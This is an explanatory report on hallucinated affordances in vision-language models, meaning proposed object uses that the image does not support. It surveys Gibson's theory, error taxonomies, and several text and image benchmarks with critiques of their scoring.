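# Hallucinated affordances in vision-language models and training to ground proposed actions in the image

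## What an affordance is and when a model has hallucinated one

Vision-language models are AI systems that take images and text and produce text. Given a picture of a room and a practical problem, they can usually pick an object and explain how to use it to solve the problem. The explanation often sounds sensible but wouldn't physically work. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes a bathroom scene in which a metal towel hook presses into a painted wall and the user wants to keep the paint from denting. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, recommended a soft microfiber towel. It dismissed the shower curtain rod as rigid and did not account for the rubber pads on the rod's ends, which were the correct answer.

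An affordance is a use or action that an object's physical properties make possible for a given agent. A hallucinated affordance is a proposed use that depends on a feature or capability the object does not have, or that the available evidence does not show. The towel answer is a borderline case, and explaining why requires some terminology.

### Gibson's concept

The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" in the 1960s. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*, he defined the affordances of the environment as "what it offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes". An affordance can be harmful as well as beneficial. For example, a knife affords cutting, but also being cut if it is held the wrong way.

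His opening example is the ground. A surface that is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough and rigid enough affords standing. A physicist could measure all four properties, but how large and rigid is "enough" depends on the animal, since a pond surface that supports a water bug will not support a person. A solid surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height is lower for a child than for an adult. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch one, because the hand must span the distance between opposite faces. A claim that an object can do a job is therefore incomplete until the agent is specified. The household tasks of Qian and colleagues assume an ordinary adult with two hands, which is reasonable for advice to a person but not for a robot with a gripper.

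Gibson also held that an object's affordances do not change with the observer's needs. A postbox affords mailing a letter even when the observer has no letter to mail. Nor, in his view, does an object's name determine its affordances. A stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or the bob of a pendulum. A person can perceive what a thing is good for without classifying it.

According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), language models can acquire knowledge of affordances mostly because people write about what objects are for. Text links an object's name to its uses and properties, such as softness for towels and rigidity for rods. In *AFFORDANCE20Q*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that most existing affordance tests reveal what the object is, so a model can recall a memorized pairing of object and use instead of reasoning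 from shape and material, as the tests' designers intended.

People misjudge affordances too. Gibson's example is an adult who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, separated the affordance from the perceptual information about it, so that either can exist without the other. An affordance is hidden when no information reveals it. It is false when the information suggests an affordance that does not exist, as when a vertical handle suggests pulling on a locked door. Norman (1999), in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, drew a similar line between real and perceived affordances and regretted having blurred it in his earlier book. A hallucinated affordance resembles a false one, but the person who pulls on the locked door has misleading evidence that it will open, while a model can attribute a use to an object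 when nothing in the picture suggests it.

### How a vision-language model produces an answer

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides vision-language models into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two. In the common design, the encoder cuts the image into small square patches, 16 by 16 pixels for example, and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a vector. It then adjusts each vector using the others, so that the vector for a patch of white tile also carries information about the sink beside it. The connecting mechanism converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes that in the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL models, the patch vectors then sit in the language model's context like the vector for any other token (a word or piece of a word).

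From there the language model writes its answer one token at a time. If *v* stands for the visual tokens, *q* for the user's question and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ for the tokens of the answer, the model assigns the answer the probability

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v,q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid v,q,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Each new token depends on the picture *v*, the question and everything the model has already written, but the formula sets no minimum for the picture's influence. If the words "shower curtain rod" already make "rigid" a likely continuation, the model can produce "rigid" with very little information from *v*.

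An unsupported claim can enter at several places along this path. Fine detail may never reach the language model. Qwen (2025), the Alibaba team behind Qwen3-VL, describes in its technical report a connecting module that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token. With 16-pixel patches, one token then covers a square 32 pixels on a side. Qian and colleagues, who fine-tuned models of this family, shrank their training images to at most 65,536 pixels, which at that rate comes to 64 tokens for a whole bathroom. A rubber pad at the end of a rod would get a fraction of one of them. (Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three levels of the encoder into the first layers of the language model, which should preserve some detail, and the test of Qian and colleagues supplies close-up views of parts on request.)

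The language model can also override visual detail that reaches it. It is trained on text before it receives any images, so it already has language priors, which are expectations from training statistics that can shape an answer whatever the image shows. Each token also conditions the next, so an early error tends to propagate. For example, an answer that has called the rod rigid will go on to explain why a rigid object cannot cushion a hook. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) lists causes that researchers have proposed for hallucination in general, including language priors, spurious correlations in the training data, weak visual features and errors in the procedure that generates the text. More than one of these causes can apply at once, and it is seldom possible to tell which from a single wrong answer.

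A model can also get an affordance wrong by failing to find the relevant part of the object. Sattigeri (2026), in *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*, asked eight models what motion a robot should apply to each of 19 objects with moving parts. Naming the relevant part in the question raised each model's accuracy by 0.32 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. The set of objects is small, but gains this large in all eight models suggest that they often can choose the right motion for a part but fail to identify the part. In the bathroom, the failure came earlier, because the model never requested the view that would have shown the pads.

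### Four different mistakes

People use "hallucination" for several mistakes that call for different remedies.

A model may name an object that is not there. In *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) showed OpenAI's GPT-4V a picture of a kitchen with a whisk beside a knife. When asked to identify several objects at once, the model called the whisk a fork, although it recognized the whisk when the question mentioned one. The researchers suspect the model made this mistake because knives and forks often appear together.

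A model may identify the right object but misread an attribute, meaning a physical property such as rigidity or a state such as wet or blocked. In another bathroom task from Qian and colleagues, an untrained 4B model proposed scraping hair and soap out of a sink overflow slot with a razor blade. It had received a description of the blade as partly visible, blocked and slightly hot, and wrote that the slight heat indicated the blade was unobstructed and safe to use.

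A model may invent a capability for a real object. For example, it might suggest using a steel teaspoon to fish a dropped screw out of a drain because the spoon will attract the screw, when the spoon is steel but not a magnet.

A model may also pick a real part and describe it correctly, but suggest using it for something it cannot do. Asked how to trim wrapping paper without a ruler or cutting mat, two untrained models in the same study chose the rubber grip of a pen. The grip does resist slipping, but it is a short, soft tube, and the task needs a long straight edge and a flat surface to work on.

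*Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a common division of hallucinations into perceptual ones (content absent from the image) and semantic ones (wrong attributes, relations or interpretations of content that is present). The fork and razor examples fit this division well enough, but the pen grip fits badly because a model can describe an image without error and still propose an impossible action, which a test that checks only descriptions will miss.

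### The error scheme of Qian and colleagues

Finer categories need more detailed descriptions of objects. *CreativityBench* (2026), a text-only benchmark from largely the same group, came with an affordance knowledge base, a structured record that links entities to their parts, parts to their attributes, and attributes to possible uses. In those terms, the shower rod is an entity, the end pads are a part, and "soft" and "high-friction" are attributes that describe the pads but not the steel tube between them.

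Qian and colleagues built their image benchmark on this record and sorted the wrong answers into three groups with seven codes.

| Group | Code | What is wrong with the proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| Physical invalidity | A1, hallucinated affordance | It assumes a feature or capability that does not exist |
| | A2, affordance mismatch | The part's shape, material or mechanics do not suit the job |
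| | A3, performance shortfall | The part could work in principle but lacks, say, reach, stability or capacity |
| Practical infeasibility | B1, destructive workaround | The user would have to break or sacrifice the object |
| | B2, context or accessibility | The part is blocked, hard to reach or unrealistic to use in the setting |
| Risk or constraint violation | C1, safety or damage risk | The use could injure someone or damage something |
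| | C2, constraint violation | The use contradicts a condition of the task |

The teaspoon would be A1 and the pen grip A2. The towel looks most like A3, because it really is soft but, as the researchers explain, may bunch up, compress or slip where a rubber pad would stay put and spread the force. The model made a worse mistake in that answer when it ruled out a real use for the rod. The scheme has no code for this mistake because it labels only the use a model proposes.

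OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labeled each wrong answer with one main code and any contributing ones. The researchers first labeled 50 cases by hand, and GPT-5.4 agreed with them on 92 percent. That is decent agreement, but 50 cases spread over seven codes leave only a handful for the rarer ones, and the figure does not show which codes GPT-5.4 confuses. The A1 labels call for particular caution because GPT-5.4 had to decide whether a claimed feature exists without seeing the object the model had chosen. It received only a picture of the correct object, the text of the model's answer and a note on why the correct part is better. A1 and A2 are also hard to tell apart, since an answer that treats a floppy lid as stiff could go under either code.

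With that caveat, mismatch was the larger problem. The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B had an A2 rate of 31.2 percent, out of 45.3 percent for all three physical codes together. So more than two thirds of the physical errors involved a part that was wrong for the job, and invented features can account for at most the remaining third. The same paper's discussion section uses "hallucination" more broadly, to cover invented attributes, unseen parts, and plausible functions that an object's geometry or material does not justify. The last of these matches the definition of A2 nearly word for word. A claim that a training method reduces hallucinated affordances could rely on either the narrow or the broad sense, so it is worth checking which. This report uses the narrow sense and keeps mismatch separate.

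### Why an unusual use is not a hallucination

A model that suggests using a house key to slit the tape on a parcel has not hallucinated an affordance, provided the key in the picture has a thin, rigid, serrated edge. Keys are made to open locks, but in Gibson's account a rigid object with a sharp edge affords cutting and scraping, whatever it is called.

A proposed use is therefore grounded if the object's inspected properties support it, however unusual the use is. Qian and colleagues call the useful kind of imagination "conditional and verifiable". A model may guess that the key could cut tape, but it then has to inspect the edge, compare it with what cutting tape requires, and check the result against the conditions of the task. Some modern keys have smooth edges, with small pits drilled into the flat of the blade. If a model is shown one of these and recommends using the serrated edge,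 it has hallucinated that edge, even though the same recommendation would be correct for a different key. If the photograph shows only the head of the key, the recommendation might work, but it is still a guess because the edge isn't visible.

A familiar use can also be a hallucination if the particular object cannot support it, as when a model says to carry a mug by its handle but the handle is missing. An answer marked wrong on a benchmark doesn't prove that the model hallucinated. Each of Qian and colleagues' tasks has a single gold solution, the one object and part that count as correct, but they say that other solutions might work in a real room. For example, a folded towel behind the hook would probably protect the paint for a while.

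## Tests in text: what models know about how objects can be used

A model may recommend the wrong object for a job because it lacks knowledge of what the right object can do, or because it has that knowledge but fails to detect the relevant feature in the picture. A text-only test helps distinguish these causes. If a written description mentions the soft rubber pads on the shower rod and the model still chooses the towel, the error can't come from how it processes images.

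Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, made the comparison directly. They wrote 20 problems, each of which took away the usual tool and offered four substitutes. One substitute would work but had no connection with the missing tool, two had a connection but would not work, and one was irrelevant. For carrying water without a glass, the options included a plate, a fork and a swimming cap, and the cap was correct. The researchers presented the same options in words and in pictures, with these results:

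| | Correct, options in words (%) | Correct, options in pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 47.3 |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved three quarters of the problems when they were described in words but fewer than half when they were shown in pictures. GPT-4o did about equally well both ways. Both models date from 2024 and the test had only 20 problems, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

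The same study also found a gap in the models' knowledge, which better vision would not have fixed. One problem was to cut a cucumber into cubes without a kitchen knife, and the right answer was a ruler. Eighty percent of people got it right. GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 mostly chose a peeler, on the grounds that a ruler isn't sharp enough. The researchers suggest that without ever handling such things, it may be hard to learn that a thin, hard edge cuts soft food.

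As Gjerde and colleagues recount, Glenberg and Robertson showed in 2000 that a statistical language program could not tell that a shirt is better than a pair of glasses for drying one's feet. By 2022 GPT-3 partly could. *TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) paired 2,368 sentences with objects mentioned in them and asked which of 15 actions, such as lifting or sitting on, a person could perform on each object. GPT-3.5 scored 0.41 and the open model Falcon-40b scored 0.43, where random answers would score 0.18. Three untrained people judged about 88 percent of a sample correctly. These scores are now out of date, but one mistake is still instructive. A small language model ranked sitting as the most likely thing to do with "table salt", apparently because it associated sitting with the word "table" and had no useful knowledge of the object.

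### A knowledge base of household objects

These tests treat an object as a single thing, so a model can pass without knowing which part does the work. The team behind *CreativityBench* wanted to test that as well. They started by building an affordance knowledge base, from which Qian and colleagues later drew their image benchmark and training data. With *e* for an entity and *p* for one of its parts, the team writes the links between parts, attributes and uses as

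$$e \to P(e) \to A(p) \to F(p).$$

For the entities, the team took eight household scenes, such as a kitchen, a garage and a garden, and sampled 50 specific objects for each. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to divide every object into at most eight non-overlapping parts that together make up the whole object. For example, a pair of reading glasses was divided into a front frame, lenses, hinges, temple arms and temple tips.

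Each part has physical attributes, which stay fixed, and state attributes, which can change. Physical attributes include shape, size, material, rigidity and weight. State attributes record whether the part is visible, blocked, wet, hot, empty or full. GPT-5.2 wrote two or three versions of each set, since a glasses frame, for example, may be plastic or steel. Combining the versions gives several variants of the same object, and each variant is a separate entity in the knowledge base.

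Finally, GPT-5.2 listed six uses for each part of each variant. A use has the form

$$f=(a,\,C_u,\,C_e,\,C_r),$$

where *a* is the action and the other three terms are conditions on the use, the environment and the recipient, meaning the thing the part acts on. One example in the team's instructions to GPT-5.2 is a glass lens that cuts or scrapes small items. The use condition is that someone breaks the lens first. There is no environment condition, although focusing light through the same lens would require a light source. The recipient must be fairly thin, not too stiff and no harder than glass, which allows tape and paper. The entry also names the attributes that make the use possible (the lens is glass, fragile, and sharp once broken) and the ways it can fail, for instance if the user can't hold a shard safely.

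Each use also has a typicality level. "Normal 0" marks what the part is for, and "Emergency 1" to "Emergency 5" mark improvised uses. Level 1 is for uses people would rarely resort to, and level 5 is for natural ones they would readily choose. The broken lens is at level 2.

The state of an object can matter as much as its material, as the team's example of a vacuum cleaner bag shows. A dry, empty bag can store other objects, while a dry, full one is dense and compressible, so it can serve as a temporary cushion. In the format above, the entity is the bag and the relevant part is its flexible body. The physical attributes can be identical, but the internal state changes from "empty" to "full", and the action changes from holding things to cushioning. Plausible conditions for holding things are that someone first takes the bag out of the machine and that the things fit through its opening.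 For cushioning, someone would still have to take the bag out, and whatever it cushions must be light enough not to burst it. A model that suggests storing buttons in the full bag has identified the right object and part but failed to account for its state.

The finished knowledge base has 3,816 entities, 26,238 parts and 157,427 affordances, plus about 288,000 physical and 125,000 state attributes. The entities appear to be variants of about 400 objects (fifty in each of eight scenes), with nine or ten variants each, so the knowledge base is less varied than one might expect from its size. There are almost exactly six times as many affordances as parts because the instructions required six uses for every part, one at each level. A screw therefore has five improvised uses whether or not five good ones exist. The instructions also told GPT-5.2 to leave out uses too rare to matter, but the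 quota conflicts with this and may have led the model to invent the kind of functions the benchmark is meant to detect.

### Checks on the annotations

GPT-5.2 wrote the annotations, so their reliability depends on how well people checked them. The team refined the instructions by hand before the full run, then reviewed 0.1 percent of the data for common sense, groundedness and factual consistency. An automatic judge passed about 98 percent of the sample, and human reviewers passed about 95 percent.

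That is a good pass rate from a small sample. If the reviewers counted affordances, they saw about 157. A 5 percent failure rate across the whole base would mean nearly 8,000 faulty entries. None of the checks the team describes involved trying a use on a real object. Reviewers could catch an entry that contradicts itself or common sense, but would be less likely to catch one that sounds right and fails in practice, such as a use that relies on a part slightly too weak for it.

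### Fourteen thousand tasks

For each task, the team picked a use from the knowledge base as the gold solution, then had GPT-5.2 write a first-person problem that the use would solve, without naming the object. For example, if the use is applying a little moisture to a surface, the problem might be a stain on a jacket with no wet cloth nearby.

A language model then compared the gold solution with other parts of the same object and with other candidate objects for the scene. It considered how accessible, safe, common and socially acceptable each alternative was. If another part of the gold object did the job better, the team sampled a new use. If another object did it better, or the choice was too close, they left that object out. They then added three, six, nine or twelve of the remaining objects to the scene as distractors.

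This process gave 14,280 tasks. In the main test, the model reads the problem and a written description of every part of every object, then names an entity and a part and explains how to use them. Averaged over ten models, the entity-correct rate was 51.5 percent and the gold-correct rate was 19.1 percent, clearly better than the roughly 14 and 2 percent expected from random guessing. But when the models chose the right object, they picked the right part only 37 percent of the time.

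Another model, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, rated the feasibility of the proposed actions from 1 to 5. The last two columns give its ratings for answers with the correct part and for answers with both the wrong object and the wrong part.

| Model | Entity-correct (%) | Gold-correct (%) | Feasibility, correct part | Feasibility, wrong object and part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 25.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
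| Llama-3-70B | 55.3 | 21.5 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1 | 18.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 35.5 | 16.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2 | 11.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Average of all ten | 51.5 | 19.1 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The team concludes that models often recognize a useful object but miss the part and physical mechanism that make it useful, and that strong general reasoning does not carry over to this skill, since the much smaller Qwen3-32B beat GPT-5.2. The feasibility ratings make the second conclusion doubtful. GPT-5.2's wrong answers were almost as feasible as its right ones, while those of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B were noticeably less feasible than their right ones. GPT-5.2 may therefore lose many points for workable solutions that differ from the gold one. It also wrote the gold solutions but recovered fewer than a fifth of them when it had to start from the problem, which would be odd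 if each task had one clearly best answer.

When the team compared the gold solutions with the models' wrong answers, the automatic judge preferred the gold solution more than 95 percent of the time, but it had been given a written argument for that solution. The team's analysis of why answers failed has a similar weakness. It found that affordance mismatch was the most common cause and that hallucinated affordance was also very frequent, but the model that assigned these causes was given only a statement of why the gold solution was better. That model classified most failures as physically invalid, which is hard to reconcile with the feasibility rating of 4.3 for GPT-5.2's wrong answers.

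People also did poorly. Ten annotators with science or engineering backgrounds attempted 100 of the tasks and got an entity-correct rate of 45.0 percent and a gold-correct rate of 14.6 percent. The team attributes this to the difficulty of keeping track of so many written attributes, which is probably part of the reason. After seeing the gold solution and its justification, the annotators rated its persuasiveness at 3.58 out of 5, so they mostly found the gold answers reasonable but not compelling. The gold-correct rate is best read as a measure of agreement with one good answer.

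### What makes the tasks harder

Models did worse when the gold use was rare, whether rarity was measured by the number of similar uses in the knowledge base or by typicality level. Improvised uses at levels 1 and 2 were harder than those at levels 3 to 5. Models may know less about unusual uses, or an awkward gold solution may leave more room for sensible alternatives, which the benchmark marks wrong. People's scores depended less on rarity, which is some evidence for the first explanation, although splitting the 100 tasks by level leaves few in each.

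Adding distractors lowered every model's score. Gjerde and colleagues also saw scores fall when they went from four options to nine, by about 10 points for GPT-4o and about 9 for people. Surprisingly, models did better in *CreativityBench* when the other objects had uses similar to the correct object's. The team suggests that several objects with a related property draw attention to that property. If three objects in the scene are absorbent, for example, it's easier to guess that the problem requires absorbency. Another possibility is that tasks with many similar distractors tend to involve more common uses, since more household objects can perform them.

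The team also raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, hoping to get more creative solutions. GPT-5.2 improved slightly, but the smaller Qwen models got worse and more often named objects or parts that were not in the scene.

Step-by-step prompting helped little too. The team told models to analyze the task, go through the relevant attributes and derive possible uses before answering. On a sample of about 1,400 tasks, GPT-5.2 went from 14.2 to 14.0 percent gold-correct and Qwen3-32B from 24.9 to 25.9 percent. Llama-3-70B and Ministral-3-14B gained between three and four points, and about as much on the full set. GPT-5.2 scored four points lower on the sample than on the full set, more than chance would explain. The sample is therefore better for comparing prompts than for judging absolute performance. In an earlier pilot on 100 problems from an older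 dataset, a similar prompt raised GPT-4.1-mini's rating for physical grounding from 3.44 to 3.54 out of 5 but made its solutions less creative.

In Gjerde and colleagues' first experiment, asking GPT-4o to evaluate each object separately had a much larger benefit, raising its score from about 74 to 85 percent, level with people. But the ordinary prompt in that experiment let the model write only the name of the chosen object. In a second experiment, where models could answer freely, the average gain across the tested models was only about 5 points. The ordinary prompt in *CreativityBench* already asks for reasoning before the answer. Together, these results suggest that models benefit from some room to reason and that prescribing the steps adds little beyond that.

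The largest drop came when models had to request the description of one object at a time instead of receiving all of them at the start. GPT-5.2 fell from 14.2 to 8.3 percent and Qwen3-32B from 24.9 to 7.0. Models tended to settle on an object early. GPT-5.2 averaged 2.6 turns per task, and it had looked at the correct object in only 8.3 percent of the tasks where it got both the object and the part wrong. Looking more is not enough alone, since Llama-3-70B inspected the correct object in 68 percent of the tasks it got completely wrong and solved fewer than 5 percent of tasks overall.

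GPT-5.2 had requested the correct object's description in only 29.8 percent of the tasks it got right. In the rest, it named the right object and part without having read about either, so it probably relied on what it already associated with the object's name.

### Hiding what the object is

Jiang and colleagues designed their benchmark to block that route. As in the game Twenty Questions, a model may ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions before it guesses which one of eight listed uses fits a hidden object. It can ask only about material, shape, size and surface. A second model rejects questions about the object's purpose or category and answers the permitted ones from a list of the object's properties. If the object is a knife and the correct use is piercing, the first model might learn that the object is metal, rigid and pointed without learning its name.

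The benchmark has 1,009 games covering 454 objects and 59 uses. It leaves out uses that depend on a hidden mechanism, such as a microwave's heating, because no question about shape or material could reveal them. GPT-4.1 generated a label for every pair of object and use, and people then verified the labels. Three additional annotators relabeled 1,298 pairs, and their majority label matched the released one 85.2 percent of the time. These labels received far more human checking than those in *CreativityBench*, though people still disagree about a fair number of them.

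The researchers tested 15 models. Five people played 30 percent of the games for comparison.

| Player | Games solved (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 64.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 45.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5 |
| Eight open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters | 14.9 to 27.4 |
| The same 20 questions in every game | 24.8 |
| Random guess | 12.5 |

Five of the eight small models beat a procedure that asks the same 20 questions every time, but by less than three points, and the other three did worse. The models did best on uses that depend on a single property, such as conducting heat, which they solved 55.2 percent of the time. They did worst on sinking in water, which depends on the material, whether the object is hollow, and whether it soaks up water. They solved it 3.8 percent of the time, well below chance, so they must have avoided that answer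 even when it was correct.

As a control, the researchers turned 295 of the games into ordinary multiple-choice questions and told the models what the object was. Scores rose to between 54.6 and 75.6 percent. Models are evidently much better at identifying what a knife can do when given its name than when given a list of its properties. They also rarely identified the object along the way. When the researchers showed four models transcripts of games they had won and asked for the object's name, the models named it correctly in fewer than 10 percent of cases.

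Reasoning about properties doesn't explain all of the difference between the two formats, because the multiple-choice version takes one step, while the game also requires models to ask good questions. Models learned most in the first five turns and very little afterwards, even though they kept asking. A simple algorithm that always chose the most informative question, without knowing the answer, solved 51.2 percent of the games, more than any of the models. A cleaner control would give models the complete property list with the name removed, to test their reasoning separately from their questions.

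The answering model's errors also affect the results. It agreed with people on 93.4 percent of 300 questions, so a game with 18 questions would contain about one wrong answer on average. These errors probably didn't distort the ranking much. When the researchers replaced the answering model with GPT-5 for six of the players, no score moved by more than 2.6 points, and only the two lowest scorers, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini, changed places.

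Jiang and colleagues also tried to supply the missing knowledge. They had a small language model extract rules from existing databases, and they added the matching rules to the player's instructions. One such rule is that something can pierce if it has a thin, pointed, rigid part. This raised the scores of the small open models by 4 to 15 points, but most of the stronger models got worse, and Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 5.9 points.

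This seems to have happened because only 67.4 percent of the games had a rule for the correct use. In those games the rules raised scores by 17.7 points on average, but in the others they lowered scores by 25 points, because models became much more likely to guess a use that came with a rule. A list of known affordances can therefore mislead a model about uses missing from the list. The harm was greatest for the strongest models because they had more correct answers to lose.

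### What a written description leaves out

All of these tests describe the objects in text, so the model does not have to perceive them. The descriptions in *CreativityBench* name each object's parts and give each part's material, its stiffness and whether anything blocks it. A model that works from a photograph has to find the part, distinguish it from the rest of the object and judge its material from its appearance. High scores on text tests would not show that a model can do any of this.

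Descriptions also include facts that a photograph can't show. While writing the knowledge base, GPT-5.2 marked each relevant attribute as something an image could show or something that needed text. In the examples it worked from, a lens's glass and round shape were visible, but its rigidity and smoothness needed text. A model given the full description never has to recognize that information about stiffness is missing, and in the guessing game it can ask for it. With only a photograph, it may have to guess or admit uncertainty, and many hallucinated affordances could come from such guesses.

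Poor scores in text don't carry over directly either. The annotators who got 14.6 percent on the written tasks handle household objects every day and would presumably do better in a real kitchen, where they could pick things up and see how the parts fit together. Images might help models for the same reason. Gjerde and colleagues' results suggest that the effect varies by model, since GPT-4o did about as well with pictures as with words, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 28 points lower with pictures. Their pictures were also easy, because each option had its own image and the models did not have to search a cluttered room or find a small part on a larger object.

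## Tests with a single image: naming functions, properties and actions

The simplest test of what a model can infer from a photograph is to show it one picture and ask what someone could do with the object in it. Suppose the picture shows a mug with its handle broken off, and the model answers that a person could drink from it, keep pens in it or hang it from a hook. This answer passes a test that gives credit for naming a valid use. To measure hallucination, a test must check every proposed use and count the hook as an error.

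The hook is a false positive, a use that the model accepts but the object does not support. A false negative is a valid use that the model misses. Precision is the share of the model's proposed uses that are valid (two out of three for the mug), and recall is the share of valid uses that the model proposes. A model that rarely accepts a use can have high precision and low recall, while a model that accepts every use has the reverse.

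The models in these studies came out between 2023 and the summer of 2025. Newer ones would probably score higher, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes models make than to how often current models make them.

### Naming one use or all of them

Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake (2025), in *PAC Bench*, separately tested three things a robot has to get right before it acts: an object's properties, its affordances, and the constraints that might block an action. They ran 17 models and variants, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 family. The paper dates the runs to April and May 2024, but the year must be 2025, since GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025.

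The affordance test covered 115 object classes. One annotator per class listed up to three common uses, which for a chair were sitting, climbing and putting things on it. The models produced their own lists of an object's uses. A language model judged whether each list contained at least one of the annotator's uses, and whether it contained all of them.

Llama 4 Scout did best on the first measure, averaging 40.9 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 24.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro 22.3 and GPT-4.1 18.5. Almost every score on the second measure was zero. Only four of the nearly 2,000 answers from all the models contained the full list.

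Most of this gap is arithmetic. If the list has *k* uses and the model names each one independently with probability *p*, then

$$P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad P(\text{all})=p^k.$$

If a model names each of three uses independently with probability *p* = 0.3, it names at least one 66 percent of the time and all three less than 3 percent of the time. A model that names at least one use 25 percent of the time has a *p* of about 0.09, so it should name all three less than once in a thousand tries. Real answers aren't independent, but the near-zero scores for naming all three add little to the scores for naming at least one. Gundawar and colleagues read the near-zero scores as a sign that models lack a full understanding of what objects are for, which is a stronger conclusion than the scores support.

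The first measure has problems too. No model got credit for any use of a fork, a spoon or a toaster. GPT-4.1 can presumably name a use for a fork, so the problem is probably in the annotators' lists or in how strictly the judge matched answers to them. The most common entry across the lists was "hold", which a model might leave out as too obvious. The average also gives every category equal weight, and almost six of Scout's points come from a musical organ, the only object in its category.

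Neither measure detects hallucination, since a model could add ten impossible uses to its answer without losing a point. The question also names the object, so a model can answer from memory without using the image.

### Properties and blocked actions

The property questions do require the picture. The model sees an object in a marked box and chooses an answer from a short list. For weight, the options are light, medium, heavy and variable. Averaged over six properties and two sources of images, Llama 4 Maverick scored 49.4 percent, GPT-4.1 scored 42.4 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 27.8 percent.

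Some of the scores are too low to be explained by failures of vision. On photographs from the web, GPT-4.1 was right about weight 4.4 percent of the time, while random guessing among four options would be right 25 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero on color for the same photographs but 50.2 percent on color in pictures from a robot's cameras. Either the models consistently chose options the annotators did not, or the scoring rejected the form of their answers. The labels can also be strange. In a related set of rendered objects, an annotator marked yogurt as hard, presumably judging the pot.

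The constraint questions come closest to measuring hallucinated affordances, because each one proposes an action that will not work. Gundawar and colleagues rendered 40 simulated scenes from three camera positions each, and photographed 53 scenes with a humanoid robot. In one photographed scene, the proposed action is putting a pen in a pen holder that is upside down. In other scenes, it is writing with a capped marker or balancing a cube on a pyramid. The table gives each model's range across camera views.

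| Model | Object that cannot fit in a box (%) | Block with another on top of it (%) | Photographed robot scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 20 | 30 to 90 | 9.4 to 18.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 50 to 70 | 9.4 to 13.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0 | 0 | 18.8 to 24.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 10 to 40 | 0 to 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 | 0 to 20 | 0 to 1.8 |

In the box task, the judge checked only whether the answer said the action was impossible, so a model that failed had accepted a use that the box's size ruled out. This is an affordance mismatch. Scores on the photographed scenes are harder to interpret because the reference answers include a reason, and a model might say no for a different reason.

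The correct answer to all 53 questions about photographs is no, and the simulated scenes are all built around an obstacle too. The test therefore can't detect whether a model refuses too often, and a model that called every action impossible would get full marks on the box task. The reachability questions are also flawed because they don't specify how far "I" can reach when asking whether "I" can pick up a block at the edge of the workspace.

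Viewpoint sometimes mattered a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed the block on top in nine of ten scenes viewed from the front, but in only three of ten viewed from the robot's own position. The sample is small, but that gap is still large. Unlike in interactive tests, the models could not ask for a better angle.

### Stable uses and changeable ones

A4Bench penalizes both omissions and inventions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs*, wrote its 2,000 questions about pictures and tried them on 17 models. Of these, 1,282 concern uses that follow from stable properties such as shape, size and material. The other 718 concern uses that are easy to misjudge or that change with circumstances:

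- Misleading appearance: a pillow looks like a fire hydrant.
- Time: fresh concrete will not bear a person's weight until it has cured.
- The individual: a stroller seats an infant but not an adult.
- Culture: a thumbs-up hails a taxi in some places.

The last of these stretches the concept, because the meaning of a gesture depends on convention and not on anything physical.

The questions refer to the object as "this object" instead of naming it, and they don't indicate how many options are correct. One sample question, about a navigational compass, includes the options finding directions, navigating in the wilderness and drawing accurate circles. Drawing circles requires a different instrument that is also called a compass. A model that selects this option has invented a function for the object in the picture, probably because the two instruments share a name.

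The main score is exact match, which requires the model to tick every correct option and no others.

| | Stable uses (%) | Time, culture or individual (%) | Misleading appearance (%) | All questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, worst to best | 81.9 to 86.0 | 78.8 to 83.1 | 84.0 to 87.2 | 81.3 to 85.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 14.8 | 8.5 | 67.4 | 18.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.9 | 14.3 | 46.0 | 17.6 |
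| o3 | 11.8 | 9.4 | 63.6 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.1 | 7.3 | 64.7 | 15.1 |
| Random guess | 1.8 | 0.8 | 44.9 | 5.6 |

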